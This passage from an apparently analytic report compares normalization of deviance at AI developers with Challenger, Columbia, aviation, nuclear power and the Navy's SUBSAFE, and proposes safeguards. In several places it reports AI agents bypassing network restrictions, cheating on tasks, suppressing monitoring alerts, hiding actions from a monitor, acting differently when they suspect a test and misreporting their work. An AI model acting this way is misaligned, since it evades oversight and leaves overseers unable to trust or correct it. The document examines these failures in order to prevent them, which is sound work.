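By that measure, the best evidence of drift comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

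Anthropic loosened this written standard because of competition. No finding had shown that an inadequately protected model was less dangerous than the company had thought. The change is drift as defined here, and it closely matches the competitive provision that Barkett and colleagues describe. Normalization of deviance would require occasions on which Anthropic had broken the pledge, seen no harm and come to regard the pledge as unnecessary. Anthropic changed its promise openly and gave a strategic reason, which engineers at Marshall and Thiokol never did.

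A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. Anthropic's stated position in August was consistent with this, since the company called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. But the argument shows at most that a lone pause achieves little. It gives no reason to think that the models need less protection, and companies can make it again whenever a competitor advances.

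Anthropic's practice, however, became stricter. Two months after it weakened the promise, it froze its training environments. After the July incidents it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. When it published its account at the end of August, most of that training had resumed with new monitors, while some environments were still waiting for a manual review. The weaker text is still a loss, because a written commitment matters most when keeping it is inconvenient, but a reader who looked only at policy documents would have misjudged what the company was doing.

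OpenAI also stopped work, according to an 18 August announcement reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Axios reported that the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. OpenAI decided that Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability, so it required its strictest security for all work on them and said that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until they met that standard. It also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, an evaluation had continued despite a known message board and forbidden network activity.

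These decisions were expensive, and an organisation that had fully normalized such conduct would be unlikely to have made them. However, they followed a break-in at another company, and almost any organisation tightens its rules after an accident, as NASA did after *Challenger*. Both AI companies also slowed down in the same weeks, so each risked losing less to the other.

OpenAI responded more strictly in September than in June, when its staff saw agents getting round network restrictions and let them continue. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the same kind of restriction and reached an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI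 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

That last decision is the strongest evidence against drift, because it rested on the company's own tests of a model that the public had not yet used. But OpenAI made it when regulators, journalists and its own staff were all watching for the next incident. The on-call advice of 27 June was a routine judgment that nobody outside the company expected to read about. Vaughan found normalization of deviance in routine decisions of that sort, and the public has seen almost none of those made by AI developers.

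## How aviation, nuclear power and submarines resist drift

Airlines, nuclear operators and the US Navy's submarine force have all built systems to expose drift in routine decisions. They built many of them after a disaster that followed a milder version of the same failure. In each case somebody had seen the milder failure, but the people who needed to know either never heard of it or did not act.

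### Reports and recordings of ordinary flights

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

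The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the scheme as a neutral party, and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call back with questions, then remove the names, add the account to a public database and send out a warning if it is urgent. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes.

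The scheme mainly counters structural secrecy, because a warning can reach other airlines without passing through the reporter's managers. But it depends on someone noticing that something was wrong, and a pilot who no longer finds a practice strange is unlikely to report it. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, cite an interview study in which experienced pilots took more risks than less experienced ones and said they had grown used to the risks of flying in bad weather.

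Flight-data monitoring fills part of this gap. Airlines use software to search recordings of ordinary flights for times when an aircraft went outside set limits, for example by coming in to land too fast or too steeply. Analysts look for patterns across thousands of flights, such as a runway where steep approaches are becoming common. Under agreements with pilots' unions, usually only a few trusted people can find out who was flying, and they talk to the crew instead of disciplining them.

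The software compares every flight with the same limit, even when crews have become used to exceeding it. Because the airline knows how many flights there were, it can also calculate how often breaches occur. An increase in voluntary reports can mean more danger or more honest reporting, but an increase in recorded steep approaches is harder to explain away. However, the airline sets the limits and could widen them if they produced too many warnings. Sedlar and colleagues describe a railway study in which some drivers routinely ran whole journeys under cautionary signals, which had largely lost their meaning.

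It is hard to establish whether either safeguard prevents crashes. The airline study described earlier found that airlines learn from near misses, but it did not show how much NASA's scheme adds. Airliners crash far less often now than in 1974, but the TWA crash led both to NASA's scheme and to an FAA requirement that airliners carry a device that warns of approaching ground. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to either one alone.

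### Investigators, regulators and the 737 MAX

An accident investigator who worked for the regulator might have to blame their own employer. Since 1975, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the FAA. Barkett and colleagues think AI needs a similar body, because the NTSB is independent of both regulator and industry and publishes its findings in full. This addresses weak oversight through independence and structural secrecy through publication.

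However, the NTSB can only recommend changes and has no power to ground aircraft. In June 1972, the cargo door of a DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB understood the near miss correctly and recommended changes to the door's lock and to the vents in the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974, the cargo door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

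The FAA has that power, but it relies on manufacturers' staff for much of its certification work. Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted the FAA to certify it as a variant of the old 737, which would spare airlines costly pilot simulator training. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of generally successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently. They also cite a congressional investigation, which found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

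The FAA used delegation for many aircraft that turned out to be safe, but that record was a weak guide to the MAX because its MCAS software had changed so much during development. The people best placed to notice the changes worked for Boeing, which wanted to sell the aircraft.

The decision to keep the MAX flying after its first crash, in October 2018, resembles the O-ring decisions more than anything in the plane's design does. The FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let them keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months later. As at NASA, an official assessment had acknowledged a danger, and a temporary measure had made it seem acceptable. Unlike at NASA, nobody could have been reassured by a lack of harm, because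 the first crash had killed 189 people.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also had a precursor, an earlier event that could have led to the same kind of accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same designer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% of full power, and the staff found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos urging the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and part of the core melted.

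President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident blamed flaws in how both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), approached safety. Two of the safeguards that followed were meant to keep warnings from getting lost.

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review events at US plants and estimate how close each came to damaging a reactor core. Suppose a cooling pump fails, its backup fails once in 100 times, and operators would get the remaining emergency procedure wrong once in ten. If these failures are independent, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

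This method directly counters the false reassurance of past success, because the calculation leaves out the fact that the plant survived. NASA had no such figure for the flights that came back with burned O-rings. But the method depends on analysts identifying the right chain of failures and having realistic failure rates for each link, so it gives no figure for a hazard that nobody has noticed.

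The other safeguard was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants visit each site, watch people work and grade the plant. Company executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Outsiders can be surprised by habits that the plant's own staff have stopped noticing, and a poor grade costs the owner money, which counters some of the production pressure. The institute keeps its evaluations confidential so that plants will be frank with it, but this means the public can't check whether its inspectors are strict.

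US nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the late 1990s than in 1980. This fits the view that peer inspection helped, though the NRC also tightened its rules and operators began training on much better simulators.

Davis-Besse had another serious problem in March 2002, when workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Rust and acid had been clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, at times so badly that staff changed them every other day. Staff had treated this as a maintenance problem, and neither the NRC's inspectors nor the industry's had recognised what it meant.

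The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that it did so largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. The NRC had asked for the inspection because another plant had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid, so the exchange of experience between plants did eventually lead to the discovery, though very late. The NRC later estimated a probability of about 6 in 1,000 that the hole and related faults would have led to core damage, well above its threshold for a significant precursor. The method could estimate this risk only after someone had found the hole.

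### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's account of the probable causes and of SUBSAFE, the safety programme that followed. Sullivan was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements when he gave the statement.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, provided this did not delay the vessel. They found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 of her joints were bad. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have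 emptied the ballast tanks. The exact cause is still unknown, but the shipyard had not followed up the bad results by checking the other joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later, with the narrow purpose of making sure that a submarine keeps water out and can reach the surface if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan stressed that SUBSAFE does not go beyond its purpose, and that mission success is only a side benefit.

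Within that boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine. Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence: weld records, test results, and signed statements that a worker did the job as required. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify work if the record is missing, however skilled the worker was. When someone later opens a certified system for repair, a separate procedure requires a record of the work, the standard it had to meet and the people who authorised, did and tested it. The Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.

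Written evidence helps keep the last exception from gradually replacing the original standard. An engineer can check a joint's record instead of assuming the joint is sound because the submarine has come back from every voyage. It also makes it harder to rely on someone's general confidence, as Marshall's managers did when they kept counting on the secondary O-ring.

SUBSAFE counters production pressure by dividing authority among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the engineering standards, and only its specialists can approve a departure from them. A third office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work. All three must be present when the programme manager asks for a submarine's certification, and each can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The official who grants the certification must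 also check that any dissent has been discussed and resolved.

The Navy grants waivers, and it changed the original criteria 37 times in 11 years before turning them into a manual in 1974. It later changed what SUBSAFE covers because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding. By this report's definition, a change like that is justified learning if the improvement is real. The Navy tries to prevent unrecorded changes and changes made by someone with a schedule to meet.

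Before each submarine goes to sea, auditors check its records and a sample of its installed equipment. Other audits cover the shipyards, contractors, fleet and headquarters. Everyone in the programme also has yearly training based on *Thresher*, in which they hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The training is meant to keep the memory of harm vivid. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that this helps mainly by removing false comfort.

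The best evidence for SUBSAFE comes from a time when it was failing. In 1984, 16 years after the Navy had last lost a submarine, it ordered an evaluation of the whole programme. A new independent safety office then carried out audits and found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer convened a group of senior specialists, whose review became more urgent after *Challenger*. They found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and that people were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. Vaughan found the same problem at NASA, but the Navy found it in its own organisation without first losing another submarine. This account comes from the Navy, but it has some credibility because it admits that the programme had slipped.

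The programme's record is impressive but harder to interpret. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. From then until Sullivan spoke in 2003 it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968 with 99 men on board. *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy had never lost a submarine that did, but it believes the programme would not have prevented her loss.

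If the Navy had kept losing a submarine every three years, it would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years, and the chance of none would have been about one in 600,000, so something had certainly improved. But the old average includes the primitive submarines of the First World War and the 1920s, and it covers fires and collisions, which SUBSAFE does not address. If losses of the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent had already fallen to one in 40 years by 1963, the chance of none in the next 40 would have been about 37% even without the programme.

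SUBSAFE had a more direct test in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the submarine reached the surface, as SUBSAFE is meant to ensure.

A criminal case showed a limit of the written evidence. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines. Signatures and audits missed the fraud for some 30 years before a colleague noticed altered records. She pleaded guilty in 2021. No hull failed as a result, probably because the submarines had enough safety margin to tolerate the steel. The Navy's clean record therefore continued while one of the programme's main safeguards was not working as intended.

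### How NASA reformed and lost Columbia

According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a NASA team closely examined the Navy's SUBSAFE programme from July to December 2002 and delivered an interim report on 20 December. Sullivan told Congress that 40 Navy staff then spent the week of 13 January 2003 at Kennedy, learning how NASA certified the shuttle as safe; *Columbia* launched that Thursday.

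About 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank and hit the left wing, opening a hole in its leading edge. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the hole and destroyed the wing, and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had come off on earlier flights, perhaps all of them. The piece that hit *Columbia* came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the shuttle. Foam had come off this spot on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the history of the foam with that of the O-rings. Sally Ride, the only person to serve on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of *Challenger*. The table sets out the main parallels.

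| | O-rings before *Challenger* | Foam before *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| What the design allowed | No burning of the rings | No foam debris striking the shuttle |
| A surprise before the accident | January 1985: hot gas passed a primary ring and reached the secondary | October 2002: a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster |
| Why NASA discounted it | Such cold was unlikely to recur | A hit of that size was unlikely to recur |
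| Repair | Under way while flights continued | Deadline moved until after *Columbia*'s flight |
| What managers asked of worried engineers | Proof that the launch was unsafe | Proof that the strike threatened the flight |

NASA had treated every earlier loss of foam from the bipod ramp as an "in-flight anomaly", a formal status that lasted until someone took corrective action. In October 2002 it gave the largest strike so far the lower status of an "action" item. NASA also classified foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. It had introduced this term after *Challenger* to draw more attention to unfamiliar problems, but, as the Board pointed out, familiar problems then got less. The term made it easier to ignore foam loss, even though it was a departure from the design.

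The O-ring and foam histories also differ. The O-ring engineers wrote increasingly worried memos, but the Board found nothing comparable for foam. Damage to the heat-resistant tiles had been normal since before the first launch, and NASA budgeted for replacing them, so foam damage looked like an added maintenance cost. Schedule pressure affected problems that NASA had already classified as minor, but it did not override every concern. When inspectors found wiring faults, or cracks in a part whose failure would clearly destroy the shuttle, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months.

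After the launch, engineers had time, which Boisjoly and his colleagues had lacked. Engineers at several NASA centres started working on the strike without being told to, and asked for military images of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the Defense Department because the request had not gone through the proper channels. They asked the team assessing the damage to show a "mandatory need" for images but did not explain how. That meant proving that the wing was in danger, which the team needed the images to do.

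The team's analysts called their calculation incomplete and uncertain, but the manager who received it considered it rigorous and left out the uncertainties when he summarised it aloud to the senior managers. Linda Ham, who chaired that group, had repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance issue. She was also due to help manage the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed.

After the *Challenger* accident, the Presidential Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from the programmes it supervised. NASA made many changes, including creating a safety office in July 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office's head did not have that authority, and safety staff across the agency still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, but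 it had not changed by 2003.

In 1996, NASA moved much of the shuttle work to a single contractor and removed tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Three years later, a team NASA had commissioned after several close calls found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002, another task force proposed that an independent safety organisation should hold one of three "keys" needed for each launch. This would have resembled SUBSAFE's arrangement, but NASA did not have such a system when *Columbia* last flew.

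Managers still believed in the safeguards. In its first briefings to the Board, NASA described a system in which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Board found that this was not true, and that the large number of reforms had encouraged the belief that the shuttle was safe. A safeguard that exists mainly on paper may therefore be worse than none, because people become less vigilant when they rely on it.

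The 87 safe missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents were also reassuring. But if the real chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as many of the engineers Feynman spoke to had thought, NASA would still have had about a 42% chance of flying that many missions safely. The run therefore gave NASA little reason to think its reforms had made the shuttle much safer than those engineers had estimated.

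Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that makes this comparison, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the comparison does not independently confirm her theory. Other evidence does not depend on her. Assessments from before *Columbia* describe the funding problem and the misuse of past success. Dillon, Madsen, Tinsley and a colleague, in work that Sedlar and colleagues describe, also counted the anomalies reported on shuttle missions. They found far more on early missions than on those before either disaster, and thought people had probably stopped reporting familiar anomalies rather than fixed them. But machines usually have fewer faults as their makers gain experience, so some of the fall may have been real.

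### What the research can establish

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed the research on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. They searched four databases, found 147 papers and kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare, two about aviation and one about nuclear power. They identified seven recurring factors:

- people getting used to a risk
- production pressure
- poorly designed procedures or workplaces
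- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- a weak response to early warnings

The review also describes how safeguards can backfire. Several papers suggest that a new protective device makes people feel safer and so more inclined to skip older precautions. In one hospital, the online system for reporting incidents was so awkward and slow that staff stopped using it for common problems, which then became part of everyday work. Some papers also note that a shortcut can be a sign of a bad rule. If nurses skip a barcode scan because the scanner keeps failing, the remedy is to repair the scanner.

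The review by Sedlar and colleagues provides little evidence on what works. Most of the papers it covers were conceptual or reused existing accident reports, and few contained new data. One researcher did all the coding. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and untested, and say they cannot recommend specific interventions.

Barkett and colleagues overstate the review's findings when they read it as consistent evidence that the same dynamics occur in every sector examined, and so belong to any organisation that manages risk under competition. Sedlar and colleagues selected papers that discussed normalization, so it is unsurprising that the papers found it. The factors also varied by industry. Eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries mentioned people getting used to risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare did.

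Researchers on high reliability organisations began by studying hazardous operations that had few serious accidents, rather than disasters. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied three such operations: US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the findings as five habits. Staff treat small failures as signs of a wider fault, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from errors, and in an emergency let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

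If these habits make organisations safer, they would act on several causes of drift at once. An organisation that treated small failures as symptoms would not have classified foam strikes as a maintenance issue, and one that deferred to expertise would have obtained the images its engineers wanted. High-reliability theory is more optimistic than Perrow's account of normal accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both theories and thought neither entirely fitted the accident.

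The main objection to this research is that it picks safe organisations after the fact. Roberts suggested identifying them as those that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Researchers who study what these organisations have in common cannot tell what made them safe, because organisations that had accidents may share the same features. NASA had some of them. The Board noted that its mission controllers were considered among the best problem-solving organisations of their kind, and its official philosophy let anyone stop work.

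A good safety record can also hide many close calls. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a long series of dangerous incidents, and the organisations involved had often not learned from them. He concluded that Perrow's more pessimistic theory fitted the history better.

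Accidents are also too rare for the safety record to settle whether a safeguard works. Suppose an industry has one major accident every 20 years on average, and a new safeguard halves that rate. The chance of 40 years without an accident would be about 14% without the safeguard and 37% with it, so even such a record would be only modest evidence that the safeguard worked. Industries also tend to introduce safeguards just after a disaster. Since disasters are rare, the following years would usually look better even if the safeguard did nothing.

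Because accidents are rare, researchers could study workers' judgment instead. Sedlar and colleagues suggest giving workers fictional scenarios and varying one factor at a time, much as Dillon and Tinsley did with near misses. These experiments could show whether a safeguard changes people's judgment, but not whether the change lasts through years of routine work.

An organisation can also judge a safeguard by whether it finds drift before an accident happens. The Navy's review in the 1980s did, and so did the team that warned NASA in 1999 about relying on past success. The Navy's technical and safety offices could refuse to certify a submarine, but the NASA team could only make recommendations, and its warning did not stop the drift.

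## Which safeguards could work for AI developers

Developers of language models would have to adapt the safeguards that other industries use. A weld that passes inspection in the shipyard stays much the same at sea, and the Navy can check it again ten years later. A developer can't count on a model behaving the same way in use as it did in testing, or on being able to repeat the test years later.

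### How a model differs from a seal

Inspectors could measure the damage to a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, but nobody can measure an AI model's tendency to cheat that precisely. METR's 2025 tests found cheating rates from 1% to 80%, depending on the task. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

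The difference is smaller than it looks, because NASA could not tell from the depth of a burn whether the next O-ring would seal. Unlike NASA, a developer can copy the model and put the copies through the same situation thousands of times. If 3,000 replays of a tempting task produce no cheating, the formula used for the shuttle flights gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of cheating, but only for that task.

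Unlike a seal, a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Records of ordinary work are therefore better evidence than test scores, as long as the model has not learned to disguise its reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that automated graders never see a model's chain of thought in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also wanted developers to track how often models recognise a test.

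Developers replace models within months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the cycle had become too fast. Quick replacement lets a developer train a fault out in months, whereas Thiokol expected some repairs to the joint to take years. But if an investigation takes longer than the release cycle, the model will have been retired by the time it ends. The goblins passed from one model to the next, so a developer should keep records by type of misbehaviour and carry them over to each successor.

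The lack of an accident record is harder to work around. Nuclear analysts can estimate how close a plant came to disaster because they have decades of failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a human reviewer notices that an agent has faked a result. A developer could measure some of these rates, for example by planting altered tests in its own engineers' review queue and counting how many they catch.

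Many people at AI companies also know Vaughan's theory, or at least the *Challenger* story. That may help them recognise the pattern, but NASA still lost *Columbia* seven years after her book was published. Barkett and colleagues recommend teaching staff about normalization anyway, as a precondition for other safeguards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the industry needed to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agreed that determined people can game any rule. Still, outsiders can check rules more easily than culture, and a worried employee can cite a rule.

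### A limit set before the test

A written standard for cheating by models would define cheating, list the tests and set the rate or severity that stops a release. Staff would have to write it before seeing the new model's results. Otherwise they would already know which limits the model passes when they chose one.

Cheating is hard to define, because looking up a known fix in a project's history is cheating in a benchmark but good sense in most jobs. A measured rate of cheating can also become a target, so that a developer trains away only the cheating its tests detect. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model, and by having a separate rule for concealment, which is bad however rarely it happens.

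Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more willing to go beyond its instructions. This kind of comparison catches a sudden decline, but it is a poor substitute for a fixed limit. If a company let each model cheat 10% more often than the last, the rate would nearly double after seven releases, though no single increase would look alarming.

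California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. This guards well against unrecorded drift, but the act focuses on catastrophic risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's plan for complying with this act and with European rules, describes a process that covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones that might get round oversight. Ordinary cheating on programming work would probably fall outside this process.

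OpenAI's September guidelines go further by calling for specific thresholds that block progress. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, and the company had not codified them when it published them.

### Exceptions that run out

A system card that records a model's tendency to cheat works like a waiver with no end date, because nobody has to revisit the decision to accept that behaviour. Developers could instead grant exceptions that expire, and record for each one the limit being waived, the reason, the person responsible and the end date. An exception should also end with the next version of the model, or as soon as the agent gets wider permissions, because either change makes the old evidence less relevant.

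Exceptions with expiry dates are easy to renew. Mulloy's launch constraint required a new decision before every flight, and he waived it each time. Renewing an exception should therefore require new evidence and the signature of someone who did not approve the original. Both take time, which is scarce for a developer with monthly releases.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages for a model: research, use by OpenAI staff and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so a fault that reviewers accept in a sealed research environment comes up again before employees get the model. However, these reviews do not limit how long a released model can keep a fault.

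### Reporting without punishment

An engineer who almost approved a faked test, or who dismissed an alert that turned out to be real, should be able to report it without risking their job, and other developers should be able to learn from the report. Barkett and colleagues recommend a version of NASA's aviation reporting scheme for AI.

Employees have reason to be wary of speaking up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would reduce reporting.

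Companies have their own legal reason to keep quiet. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI has built models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive monitors. He also cited OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has. A company's lawyers could easily conclude from the case that disclosing less is safer.

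A reporting scheme for AI could protect only reports of near misses, as NASA's does. Protecting companies from all liability would be a mistake, because a firm could then escape the consequences of a break-in by confessing to it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends trying out protection for near-miss reports. It also recommends making it compulsory to report near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use.

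Existing rules are much narrower. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. State officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but Kara notes that European rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons between developers. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include notifying the government and confirming containment before agents resume work.

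### Outsiders inside the company

Outside testers can find that a model cheats, but to learn whether the company has grown used to the cheating, they also have to read its training records and internal messages and interview the people who decided to carry on despite it.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let such evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September both firms, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

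Anthropic had put much of its promise into practice by mid-October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. OpenAI announced its own version, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have set out their terms in detail. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's statement, and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

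| Outside team | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic cannot block a report, but may ask METR to remove narrow categories such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, working on whether models secretly subvert their developers | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo needs its formal confirmation to publish what staff said unless it can establish the point independently |
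| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with OpenAI ruling on each request for more | OpenAI may redact non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

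The scope is a bigger limitation than the length. METR's assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, though METR had also asked to study internal incidents. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An investigation of normalized deviance would have to answer that question, which the July investigators also had to leave out.

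Limited access can still be useful. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary.

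The arrangements at Anthropic have weaknesses too. Before METR's team arrived, Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued of METR's team, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but Krell noted that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades.

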